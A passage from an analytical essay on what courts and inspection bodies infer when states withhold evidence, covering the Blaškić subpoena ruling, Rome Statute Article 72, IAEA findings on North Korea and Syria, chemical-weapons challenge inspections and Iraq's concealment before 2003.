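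Russia's absence may have mattered less to the proof than in a disappearance case. An international investigation had gathered evidence about MH17 for years, and a Dutch court had convicted three men over it in 2022. For the occupied territories, Ukraine relied on the idea of an "administrative practice", a pattern of repeated violations that the authorities allegedly tolerate (Strasbourg Observers, 2025). This resembles the first step in Velásquez Rodríguez and lets a claimant prove a great deal with evidence from victims and outside observers, without the respondent's files.

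### Croatia's documents and the Blaškić decision

A criminal court has a different problem, because the state that holds the documents is not on trial. In 1997 the ICTY was preparing to try Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. Prosecutors wanted documents from Croatia that they believed would prove its part in Bosnian Croat operations in central Bosnia, according to IWPR's *Subpoena Appeal Hearing* (1997). Croatia refused, citing sovereignty and national security, and pointed out that the ICJ had let Britain withhold its naval orders in Corfu Channel.

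The appeal judges of the ICTY rejected the comparison with the ICJ. They reasoned that states are not obliged to comply with the ICJ's requests for documents, whereas Article 29 of the tribunal's statute requires states to comply with its orders and makes no exception for security. If a state could withhold military papers simply by citing security, it could wreck a war crimes trial, because such papers often show who commanded whom. The judges set aside the subpoena to Croatia because they could not punish a state, but they held that the tribunal could issue binding orders to states. If a state disobeyed, the tribunal could make a formal finding and report it to the United Nations Security Council.

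The judges also limited what the tribunal could demand. An order had to identify specific documents, explain their relevance, avoid imposing an excessive burden and give the state enough time to comply. For real secrets, they suggested that a single judge read the papers in private, with only the state represented and no transcript. The state would supply its own certified translations, so that no tribunal translator needed to see the originals. The judge would return any papers that were irrelevant or whose sensitivity outweighed their value to the trial. The judge could also let the state black out parts of the rest if a senior official explained why under oath.

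A state acting in good faith could withhold one or two exceptionally delicate documents of little relevance even from the judge's private reading. The responsible minister would have to swear to having personally examined each document, describe it briefly, and explain why it mattered little and why the state wanted to withhold it. If the reasons did not persuade the judge, the tribunal could find that the state had not complied.

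The tribunal sentenced Blaškić to 45 years in March 2000. Croatia's government had changed that winter, after the death of President Franjo Tuđman, and the new government opened archives that the old one had kept closed. In 2004 the appeal judges cut the sentence to nine years, partly because of new evidence that included documents from those archives. An inference that the withheld papers would have hurt Blaškić could therefore have been badly wrong. Croatia had its own reasons for secrecy, and its interests differed from his, so its refusal was poor evidence about him.

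### Article 72 of the Rome Statute

Of all the treaty provisions on this subject, Article 72(7) of the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* comes closest to a written rule on what a court may infer from a secrecy plea. States adopted the treaty in 1998, the year after the Blaškić decision, and it created a permanent court (the ICC) for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. A member state may refuse a request for evidence only on grounds of national security, and the following steps then apply:

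1. The state informs the Court that, in its own opinion, disclosure would prejudice its security.
2. The state works with the prosecutor, the defence or the judges, as the case requires, to find a co-operative solution. They can narrow the request, look for another source, or agree on a summary, redactions or a closed hearing.
3. If that fails, the state notifies the Court and gives its reasons, unless describing them would itself cause harm.
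4. The judges decide whether the evidence is relevant and necessary to establish the guilt or innocence of the accused.
5. If it is, they may ask for further consultations, including private hearings with the state alone.
6. If they conclude that the state is using the security ground in breach of its obligations, they may refer the matter to the Court's member states, or to the Security Council if the Council had sent the case to the Court.
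7. They may also draw an inference in the trial "as to the existence or non-existence of a fact".

In this situation the judges cannot order the state to disclose the evidence. They can do so only in other circumstances, such as when a state intervenes to stop someone else from releasing its documents. Charlotte Beaucillon's commentary on the article describes a state-centred mechanism in which the Court negotiates first and can at most draw consequences from a refusal. *International Criminal Tribunals and State Sources of Proof* (2004) contrasts the Rome treaty's more protective rules with the power that the Yugoslav tribunal claimed in Blaškić to review a state's security claims. The rules differ because the Security Council imposed the tribunal on states, while the states that negotiated the Rome Statute were writing rules for themselves.

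The judges may draw the inference in step 7 without finding bad faith in step 6, and even if the state was entitled to refuse, as long as the inference is appropriate in the circumstances. It must be limited to a particular fact, and it is available only after the parties have tried every reasonable way of sharing the evidence. Because the judges draw it "in the trial of the accused", it is not a finding against the state. It can favour the defendant. For example, if a government withholds orders that might show that a general never commanded the unit in question, the judges can infer that he did not. Inferring guilt because someone else withheld evidence would be much harder to justify, since the treaty forbids reversing the burden of proof against an accused person.

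### Between states of equal power

Alina Miron had doubts about applying the human rights rules to disputes between governments because, in her view, the European Court of Human Rights compensates for the weakness of individuals. The European Convention already offers a partial test, because it allows one state to sue another. The Court's *Q&A* (2025) counted 15 such cases pending in July 2025. In Georgia v. Russia (I), decided in 2014, Georgia said that two Russian police circulars had ordered the expulsion of Georgians in 2006. Russia withheld the circulars as state secrets. The Court found a breach of Article 38 and held that there was a strong presumption that Georgia's account of their contents was credible. It applied its usual approach even though the applicant was a government.

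Georgia, though, was much the weaker party and had many expelled citizens as witnesses. The rule works differently between two states of equal power than between a state and a bereaved father. Each state has satellites, intelligence services and allies, so a refusal leaves it less helpless, and it may be withholding evidence itself. Even in the Litvinenko affair, the British inquiry heard some of its evidence in closed session. If a claimant can make a thin public case, keep its best evidence secret and then demand that its opponent disprove the charge, shifting the burden of proof rewards the claimant for secrecy while penalising the respondent for it.

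The claimant's motives matter too. Mehmet Timurtaş wanted to know what had happened to his son and had no use for Turkish military secrets, but a rival state might bring a weak complaint to get such secrets. The limits Blaškić set on what a tribunal may demand, and private reading by one judge, are therefore more important between rival states than in the cases for which judges devised them. The rivals would also have to agree on the judge. They would find it easier to accept a comparison of documents without anyone reading them, as the judges proposed in Timurtaş, but this works only when the question is whether two things match.

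A mistaken finding can also do more harm in an arms control dispute than in a human rights case. The Inter-American Court stressed in 1988 that its purpose was to protect and compensate victims, not to punish states. In Akkum, the European Court awarded the applicants a total of 81,100 euros for their suffering, plus 57,300 euros for one family's financial loss. If it was wrong to shift the burden of proof, Turkey paid a modest sum and suffered some embarrassment. A false finding that a major power had broken an arms treaty could lead its rivals to impose sanctions or abandon the treaty themselves. That is a reason to require a stronger prima facie case before shifting the burden in disputes between states, but not to ignore a refusal of access.

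The duty to answer transfers more easily because it depends on what a treaty provides, not on which party is weaker. The ICTY distinguished Corfu Channel by comparing the wording of two statutes. It also described ordinary legal co-operation between equal sovereigns as "horizontal" and its own authority over states as "vertical", since that authority came from the Security Council. Equal states can still accept a duty like Article 38 by consent, as WTO members did when they accepted a duty to answer panels. Enforcing such a duty is harder. Russia called the 2025 judgment "null and void", and a tribunal that reports a refusal to the Security Council will get little help if the refusing state has a veto.

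## North Korea, Syria and the chemical weapons treaty: when inspectors are refused

Almost every state without nuclear weapons has accepted a duty to open its nuclear sites to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors report whether they can confirm the declaration. Unlike in a lawsuit, no claimant has to prove a breach. A court that cannot tell whether a state broke a treaty normally has to rule for that state. If inspectors cannot tell, they must report this, and the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors may then report the state to the United Nations Security Council. A refusal can therefore lead to a formal finding against a state even when nobody has proved that it has a weapon.

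### The rule in the standard safeguards agreement

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers and requires every other member to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a standard text from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153. UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, explains that the IAEA must verify that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. Correctness is easier to check because inspectors can weigh and sample whatever the state shows them, whereas to confirm that nothing is missing they may need to see places the state never mentioned.

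Under paragraph 19 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency's Board may report a state if inspectors are "not able to verify" that all its nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, even if the Board has not found that any was diverted. The Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

This resembles a burden of proof on the inspected state, but the Board says only that it does not know the disputed fact, and does not decide it against the state. The word "may" also leaves the decision to a vote among governments, some of which are friendly to the state concerned.

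The Agency can seek access beyond its routine visits through a special inspection. North Korea's agreement contained the standard rules on this, which the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces. The Agency may ask for a special inspection when its information, including the state's explanations, is not adequate for its task. The two sides must then consult at once. Access to a new location normally needs the state's agreement, and a dispute could go to arbitration, which might take months. But if the Board decides that the access is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to grant it without waiting for arbitration. The agreement does not exempt military sites.

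### North Korea's samples

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. The next month it declared a small quantity of plutonium. It said it had extracted the plutonium from damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon, in a single operation in 1990 at an unfinished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the radioactive waste stored at the plant. Extracting plutonium from spent fuel produces both, so if they came from the same fuel, their isotopes should have corresponded, but they did not. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared them to two gloves from different pairs. There should be more plutonium to match the waste, and more waste to match the plutonium. The analysis also suggested that plutonium had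 been extracted several times instead of once, but it could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

The missing waste was easier to look for than the missing plutonium. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

In September 1992 North Korea let two Agency officials into a building near the laboratory. They saw a single storey containing some military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction later showed them that the building also had a lower storey, now hidden by landscaping. Its layout strongly suggested waste storage. Other pictures showed what looked like a second waste store elsewhere at Yongbyon. Someone had removed the road to it, planted trees and shrubs, and was covering it with earth. The officials also visited another suspected site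 that September, decided it was unrelated to nuclear work, and dropped it from their inquiries.

The Agency asked to return to the building and to take samples there and at the second site. North Korea refused, saying that both were military and not nuclear. It also objected to the Agency's use of information from a third party, meaning American intelligence. The Agency replied that it was interested only in the space under the building's floor, and it later offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets, provided that inspectors could still take samples.

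On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, the first the Agency had sought at an undeclared site. The Board met in closed session later that month, looked at the satellite pictures, and declared access essential and urgent. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the NPT, citing a joint US-South Korean military exercise and what it called the Agency's partiality.

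### What the Board found about North Korea

On 1 April 1993, the Board found by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions, that North Korea was in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and that the Agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. China and Libya voted against. The Board did not find that North Korea had hidden plutonium, though Blix told the Security Council that the Agency's results suggested that it had.

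According to the IAEA's report, North Korea's refusal violated its general duty to co-operate and the specific articles on access. The Board based its non-compliance finding on the refusal, treating it as a breach in itself (the last of the six responses in the river example), so it did not need an adverse inference about what lay under the floor.

The samples explain why the Board took the refusal so seriously. Without them, the Agency would have had only satellite pictures of earthworks and a building with a basement, supplied by the United States, North Korea's main enemy. The samples came from North Korea's own plant, so nobody could dismiss them as American propaganda. Blix said there was "prima facie evidence" that the sites were relevant, and he used it to justify a demand for access, whereas a claimant in court would have used it to seek a ruling on the facts.

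The refusal supported the suspicion about the two sites. The Agency had made a narrow request and offered to work around the military equipment, so North Korea could easily have ended the dispute if the basement was ordinary. (Turkey was in a similar position when it refused to let investigators compare two documents, even without reading them.) But North Korea may have had other motives. It was still formally at war, and giving way over one military site might have invited requests for others. The refusal also could not show how much plutonium was missing. This mattered most, because a few grams would have meant a false declaration, while several kilograms might have been enough for a bomb.

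The IAEA was never able to verify North Korea's 1992 declaration. In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining, and in June North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT one day before it was due to take effect. A year later it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing its history. An agreement with the United States in October 1994 froze the plants but postponed the inspection of the two sites. In a report for a Board meeting in January 2003, the IAEA said it still could not verify the declaration. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty that month and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

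The test confirmed that North Korea wanted a weapon but did not show what the country had concealed in 1992, because the plutonium could have come from the fuel it unloaded in 1994 and processed after the inspectors left. The Board's cautious wording has therefore remained accurate. It reported North Korea's refusal and its own inability to verify, which persisted after the test.

### Syria's bombed building

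On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. By the end of October Syria had levelled the site and removed or buried the remains. The following spring the United States told the IAEA that the building had been an unfinished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help and not yet loaded with fuel. The IAEA complained that nobody had told it in time, and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

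Syria let inspectors visit Dair Alzour once, in June 2008. Their samples contained graphite, stainless steel and particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said that the building was for missiles and that the uranium came from the bombs that destroyed it. It then refused further access to the site, to the places where it had taken the debris, and to three other locations reportedly connected with the site. It maintained that all of them were military and non-nuclear, so it had no further obligations to the inspectors. The Agency replied, as it had to North Korea, that military sites were not exempt, and offered to protect sensitive information.

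By May 2011 the IAEA had waited almost three years. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) tested Syria's explanation of the building and the reactor explanation against the physical evidence, and concluded that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor".

Satellite images showed a building with the dimensions of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Pictures taken just after the bombing showed what looked like a containment structure, heat exchanger rooms and a pond for spent fuel. Because two member states had supplied these pictures, the Agency bought its own radar image, which was consistent with them.

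The water supply was harder for Syria to explain. Pipes connected the building to pumps on the river, with a return pipe leading back to the river, and the pumps could cool a 25-megawatt reactor. Syria said the pumps fed a water treatment works five kilometres away, but no pipe connected them to the works before the bombing. Syria laid one afterwards and removed parts of the return pipe. A missile store would not have needed so much water, and the building's openings did not suit missiles either.

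The Agency thought the uranium was unlikely to have come from bombs, because of the particles' shape and how they were spread over the site. Syria's atomic energy commission had also made a suspicious purchase of large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but according to the shipping papers it was for acid filtration. The commission had stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

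According to a footnote in the report, absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is not possible, so the Agency must draw "reasonable" inferences from all the available information. This standard is much lower than the ICJ's in genocide cases, where the evidence must leave the court fully convinced. The difference is defensible because the consequence here was a report to other bodies and a request to co-operate.

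### How much depended on Syria's refusal

Syria refused the Agency access to Dair Alzour and to the three related locations, but the Agency reached a firm conclusion only about the bombed building at Dair Alzour, where it had images, samples and a survey of the pumps. It had almost nothing on the other three locations except the allegation and the refusal, and it declined to assess their purpose, even provisionally.

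Syria's refusal to cooperate weakened its defence. The Agency complained that Syria's statements lacked detail and documents, and it gave them little weight. A genuine missile building would have left plans and contracts, just as a real counter-insurgency campaign would have left orders in Myanmar's files. Inspectors could also have examined the building's debris.

Co-operation helped Syria in another part of the same investigation. Inspectors had found uranium particles at a small research reactor that Syria had declared, and Syria's first explanations failed when the Agency tested them. Syria then admitted to some unreported experiments and, in April 2011, let inspectors sample a plant at Homs where it said the uranium originated. The results were consistent with its account, and the Agency moved the matter to routine inspection despite the reporting failure.

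The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the resolution its Board adopted on 9 June, found that Syria had broken its agreement by building a reactor without declaring it and by failing to supply the design. The resolution also expressed "serious concern" about Syria's lack of co-operation but did not treat it as the breach. The North Korean finding was nearly the reverse, because there the breach was the refusal of access and the hidden material remained unproven.

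The resolution also went further than the report it was based on. Its preamble repeats "very likely", but its finding refers to Syria's "undeclared construction of a nuclear reactor" as a fact. The Board did not explain how sure it had to be before dropping the qualification. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that Syria had had ample time to co-operate and that the Agency nevertheless "had obtained enough information to draw a conclusion".

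Seventeen states, fewer than half of the Board, voted for the resolution, while six voted against and eleven abstained. Russia and China voted against it, and Russia argued that a building that no longer existed was not a threat. The Security Council discussed the report but took no action.

### What the Agency found after 2024

Syria opened the remaining sites gradually. In 2024, while Bashar al-Assad was still president, inspectors took samples at the three related locations. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that these contained processed uranium. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, agreed in June 2025 to unrestricted access. In a letter of 17 July 2026, the new government told the Agency about a site where it had found nuclear material.

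At Dair Alzour, excavation uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. Inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach a hidden store of uranium, according to *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026). *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the store held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, and that the Agency established that Syria had made the reactor's fuel at a plant inside the country. On 9 September 2026 the Board ended the non-compliance finding by consensus. The European Union's statement to the Board that month noted that these findings confirmed the Agency's earlier assessment (EU, 2026).

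The Agency was right about the reactor in 2011. It was also reasonable to say nothing about the other three locations, although at least one had a connection to uranium. A general inference that Syria was hiding nuclear activity at all of them would have been partly right at best. It also would not have revealed where the fuel was, which the Agency learned only from the new government.

The discoveries do not show why Syria built the reactor. Rafael Grossi, who now heads the Agency, said its design was very efficient for producing material for weapons, but added that "intentions cannot be judged". *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (Zappei, 2026) reports that Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, saw no evidence of a weapons programme in Syria and suggested that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea. If the fuel rods cannot establish Syria's purpose,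 a refusal to show them could hardly have done so, and the Board was right to find only that Syria had an undeclared reactor.

The finding did not give inspectors access to the fuel, however. Tonnes of uranium remained outside safeguards for fifteen years, through most of a civil war. A change of government finally opened the site. Similarly, a new government in Croatia released the files that its predecessor had withheld from the Yugoslav tribunal.

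Inspectors have not returned to the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. According to Murphy, the Agency said in September 2026 that it had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. That statement concerns what the Agency can verify and is not a finding that Iran has diverted any of the uranium.

### The duty to offer another way

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with secrecy in more detail than the nuclear agreements. Under Article IX, any member may demand a challenge inspection of a place it names on another member's territory to resolve a concern about possible non-compliance, and the suspected member must admit the inspectors. The inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex sets out the procedure.

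The negotiators wanted inspectors to be able to go anywhere, but no major power wanted rivals in its laboratories. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at any place and at very short notice. By 1991 it had become worried about its own secret programmes and joined several allies in supporting limits. Under the resulting treaty, the inspected state has the right to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons but must make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance.

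The chemical weapons treaty protects a state's secrets through managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits. Under the treaty's annex, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to showing only whether a sample contains chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products. Where there are many sensitive buildings, it may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number at random. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

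A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to provide other means of answering the concern that led to the inspection. It must also try to show that anything it covered or closed off is unrelated to that concern. Under the annex, it might do this by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

Suppose a government suspects that one hall of a rival's missile factory makes nerve agent. The owner may cover the missiles, but making nerve agent also requires reaction vessels, special ventilation and waste disposal. Inspectors could examine the ventilation, take a sample from the drain and run a test that reports only the listed chemicals. They might get a good answer without learning anything about the missiles. A state that refused even the drain sample would have a much weaker claim to be protecting a missile design.

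This works because inspectors can answer their question without learning the secret. The same was largely true at Yongbyon, where the Agency wanted a sample from under the floor and had no interest in the equipment above it. Syria could have shown inspectors the debris of its alleged missile building, or a few construction papers with the military details blacked out. This would have been harder in the Bosnian case, because the passages Serbia called secret might have contained the decisions at issue.

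Nuclear inspectors later obtained a similar rule in the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional supplement to the safeguards agreements. The protocol allows managed access and, in some situations, obliges a state that cannot admit inspectors to satisfy them by other means. Syria had not accepted the protocol in 2011, and the Board urged it to do so.

The duty to offer alternatives does not shift the burden of proof. A state that sincerely makes every reasonable effort but fails to convince the inspectors has not breached the duty, and the treaty does not presume that it has chemical weapons. But a state cannot meet the duty merely by declaring a room secret. The inspectors' final report must assess how much access and co-operation they received, so governments get a detailed account of what the state offered rather than only a note that it refused.

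### The timetable and the vote

The timetable is short, because evidence of chemical production is easier to remove than a reactor:

- **Before arrival.** The state that wants the inspection sends its request to the OPCW's director general and Executive Council at the same time, with the information behind its concern. The inspected state must learn the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches its point of entry, usually an airport.
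- **Within 12 hours of arrival.** The inspected state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
- **Within 24 hours.** If it objects to the boundary that the request drew around the site, it proposes another.
- **Within 36 hours.** It brings the team to the site, where the two sides may go on negotiating about the boundary.
- **Within 108 hours.** It lets the team in, under managed access if it wishes.
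- **After entry.** The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more. The final report is due within 30 days.

With the minimum notice, the state could therefore have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. That is long enough to move documents or a few drums of chemicals, but probably too short to dismantle a production line and remove every trace from the pipes, particularly while the state has to log its own traffic and inspectors are watching the exits.

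Only the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, can stop the inspection. It can do so only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. According to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes on a full council. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may take part in the decision.

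Under the chemical weapons treaty, the inspection goes ahead if the Council does nothing. When a state resists a special inspection, however, the IAEA's Board must decide that the access is urgent before it can insist. The suspected state's allies can therefore block a special inspection by denying it a majority, whereas under the chemical weapons treaty they must find 31 governments overnight that are willing to call the request abusive. The 2011 resolution on Syria received 17 votes out of 35 after three years of refusals, so the default could easily decide whether inspectors get in.

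The default favours the accusing state, so after the inspection the Council reviews the report and considers both whether a breach occurred and whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, the Council may consider making that state pay for the inspection.

### Why no state has used it

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for inspectors to check.

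The main deterrent to requesting an inspection is probably the risk that inspectors will find nothing. The accused state has some days to prepare, the accuser's intelligence may be out of date, and many chemicals have innocent uses. If inspectors go to the wrong building, the accused can claim to have been cleared, while the accuser loses credibility and has perhaps exposed a source, since the request must explain the basis for the concern. The accuser may also face a request in return to inspect a site it would prefer to keep closed.

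Governments also have gentler options. They can ask each other for clarification, privately or through the Council, and expect an answer within ten days. In Syria, the OPCW created separate teams to investigate what had happened at the scenes of reported chemical attacks, but these teams had no general right to enter whatever building a member state named.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have used Article IX in April 2018. They instead bombed three Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on Douma. One target was the Barzah research centre near Damascus, where OPCW inspectors had seen nothing inconsistent with the treaty during visits the year before. The proposal had advantages, since the allies could have directed inspectors to the particular rooms they suspected, and a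 Syrian refusal would have been a clear breach of the treaty. But they wanted to deter another attack as well as establish facts, and an inspection that found a clean laboratory would have made both harder.

Having someone other than the accuser carry out the inspection might also help. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, counted verification arrangements in 31 arms control agreements and found that institutions such as the OPCW conduct 9 of the 13 that involve a challenge, although they run only 21 per cent of arrangements overall. Thirteen is a small number, and the study counted what treaties provide for, including the chemical weapons treaty's challenge procedure, which nobody has yet used. Still, a state is more likely to open a military site to an international team than to officers from the country that accused it.

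Some defenders of the procedure think it deters violations even if unused. That may be true of a large factory, which a state could not hide in five days. But deterrence becomes less plausible the longer governments go without requesting an inspection, because a violator can see that they are reluctant, and the first request will look like an extraordinary accusation instead of an ordinary use of the treaty. There is also no case law on the annex's most useful phrase, "every reasonable effort". Member states have held mock inspections, but the Council has never had to decide whether a government met that standard by covering half a building and offering inspectors a view from the doorway.

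## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: an inference from concealment that proved wrong

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq. Their main stated reason was that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iraq had no usable stockpile and no active programme to make one, though American troops later found about 5,000 chemical munitions from the 1980s, mostly corroded. Western governments had inferred that Iraq had these weapons largely from its record of lying to inspectors and its failure to show what had happened to its earlier weapons. Iraq did conceal banned work for the first four years after the 1991 Gulf War, which helps to explain why so few analysts noticed when it stopped.

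### A duty to account

On 3 April 1991, the Security Council adopted resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, and the laboratories, factories and materials used to develop and make them. It then had to let inspectors supervise their destruction. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) for this work and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. An agreement that May allowed inspectors to go anywhere in the country without notice, take samples and copy any record.

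Iraq's first declarations were false. In August the Council responded with resolution 707, which demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" and forbade Iraq to move or destroy anything relevant without UNSCOM's consent.

In effect, Iraq now had the burden of proof. The embargo on its oil would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, and any permanent member could veto that agreement, so the embargo would continue as long as the facts were unclear. This was a reasonable rule for a state that had just invaded its neighbour, had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and held all the records.

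### From "unaccounted for" to "still held"

UNSCOM checked Iraq's declarations using a material balance. Inspectors added up what Iraq had imported and made, subtracted what it had used and what they could confirm it had destroyed, and asked about the remainder. The figures below, for munitions filled with chemical agents, come from the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq’s proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999.

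| Iraq's account, 1981 to 1991 | Munitions | Confirmation by inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Filled | about 130,000 | Incomplete, for lack of records |
| Used in combat | over 101,000 | Incomplete, for lack of records |
| Left in January 1991 | about 28,500 | See the next four lines |
| Destroyed under UN supervision | about 22,000 | Full |
| Destroyed by coalition forces in 1991 | about 5,500 | Partial |
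| Destroyed by Iraq alone | about 500 | Partial |
| Lost | about 500 | None |

The last four lines add up to the 28,500 that Iraq said it had left. Combat use is by far the largest entry, and it is the weak one because nobody could count the bombs that Iraq had dropped in the 1980s. In 1998 an UNSCOM inspector found an Iraqi air force document that gave a lower figure for those bombs than Iraq had declared. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, put the gap at 6,526 bombs. That many bombs could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

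Those 1,000 tonnes were the difference between two Iraqi accounts, and no inspector had ever seen them. Believing that Iraq still had them in 2003 meant assuming that the lower figure was right, that Iraq had made and filled the extra bombs, that they had survived both the 1991 war and any secret destruction, and that their contents still worked. The last assumption was doubtful, since UNMOVIC reports that Iraq's wartime chemical weapons were too poor in quality to store as a reserve (though mustard gas can keep for many years). Hans Blix, formerly of the IAEA and by then chairman of UNMOVIC, mentioned the 1,000 tonnes to the Security Council in February 2003 and added, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist."

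For anthrax, inspectors also had to estimate production from imports of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991. Inspectors thought it might have made 7,000 litres more. In January 2003 Blix reported that Iraq had left some growth media out of its latest declaration, enough for about 5,000 litres. According to *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, part of the British Chilcot inquiry's report, the omission looked deliberate because Iraq had declared the same material before and the pages had been renumbered. By March Blix's own staff had come close to the inference he warned against. A confidential UNMOVIC draft, quoted by The Washington Post (2003), stated a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had escaped destruction and might still exist.

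UNMOVIC concluded in 2006 that Iraq had apparently destroyed all its bulk biological agents in 1991, though it might have made more than it declared. Iraqi scientists told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in Baghdad. They had hidden this from the inspectors because they feared Saddam's anger if he found out. The inspectors were therefore right to disbelieve Iraq's account of the destruction, even though the anthrax no longer existed.

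### 1991 to 1995: a real programme to hide

Iraq told the United Nations in 1991 that it had no biological weapons programme. Before the first biological inspectors arrived that August, Iraqi staff cleaned the production sites, removed the documents, renovated buildings and prepared cover stories. They presented the main plant, Al Hakam, as a civilian factory for products such as single-cell protein.

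Inspectors who went there in September noticed anti-aircraft defences, bunkers and a weak economic case for making protein in the desert. But their samples came back negative, and they assumed that a plant with so little protection against leaks could not handle dangerous germs. In fact, the Iraqis had accepted the risk of leaks. Foreign intelligence services did no better. According to UNMOVIC, none of the sites that governments named to the inspectors was part of the biological programme, and no government named three of the plants that were part of it.

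The inspectors eventually exposed the biological weapons programme by examining Iraq's imports of growth media. Iraq had imported many tonnes more than its hospitals could use and had no good explanation for the excess. In July 1995 it admitted having made biological agents in bulk at Al Hakam. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan. Fearing what Kamel would reveal, the government handed over a large store of documents that it said he had hidden on his chicken farm. It then admitted that it had made biological agents at two more plants and had filled 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs with them. Iraq had earlier claimed to have done only laboratory research on the nerve agent VX, but in 1996 it declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes.

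Anyone who inferred that Iraq was concealing a banned programme would therefore have been right. The growth media strongly supported that inference, because such a large quantity had few innocent uses. But inferring that Iraq still had biological weapons would probably have been wrong even then.

The thoroughness of the first inspections had surprised Saddam, and in July 1991 he ordered the secret destruction of large numbers of undeclared weapons. *Misreading Intentions*, a 2006 CIA review summarised by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2006), called this a "fateful decision" because Iraq also destroyed the records that could have proved what it had done. Until 1995, Iraq continued to hide the history of its programmes, along with equipment, missile parts and documents that would have helped to restart them.

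### After 1995: little left to show

Kamel told United Nations inspectors in Amman that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons on his orders. His revelations about Iraq's past lies became famous, but this claim did not become public until 2003.

The CIA now thinks that Iraq's major concealment efforts ended in 1995. *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports* (Kerr, 2006) describes how the change of policy backfired. Iraq handed over documents in a real attempt to come clean, but tried to save face by blaming Kamel for hiding them. Each disclosure also proved that Iraq had lied before, so the inspections became more intrusive. Saddam concluded that the Americans were using the weapons issue as a pretext to overthrow him, and Iraq stopped co-operating. The inspectors left in December 1998.

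Outsiders had some reason to miss the change, because it was not clear-cut. In 1997 inspectors identified another 325 pieces of production equipment and 275 tonnes of ingredient chemicals that Iraq had kept from its old chemical weapons programme. But the inspectors found no sign that Iraq had made chemical or biological weapons since 1991.

An adverse inference does not fit the missing records well. Iraq destroyed them in 1991, when they would have exposed weapons it denied having, but a few years later they would have been its best defence because they could have shown what had happened to those weapons. Courts have good reason to be hard on a party that destroys evidence, but Iraq's motive in 1991 was poor evidence of what weapons it had in 2002.

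### Why Iraq went on obstructing

American forces captured millions of pages of Iraqi records and many of the officials who had written them. Investigators and historians have used both to explain why the Iraqi government kept acting as if it had much to hide when little was left.

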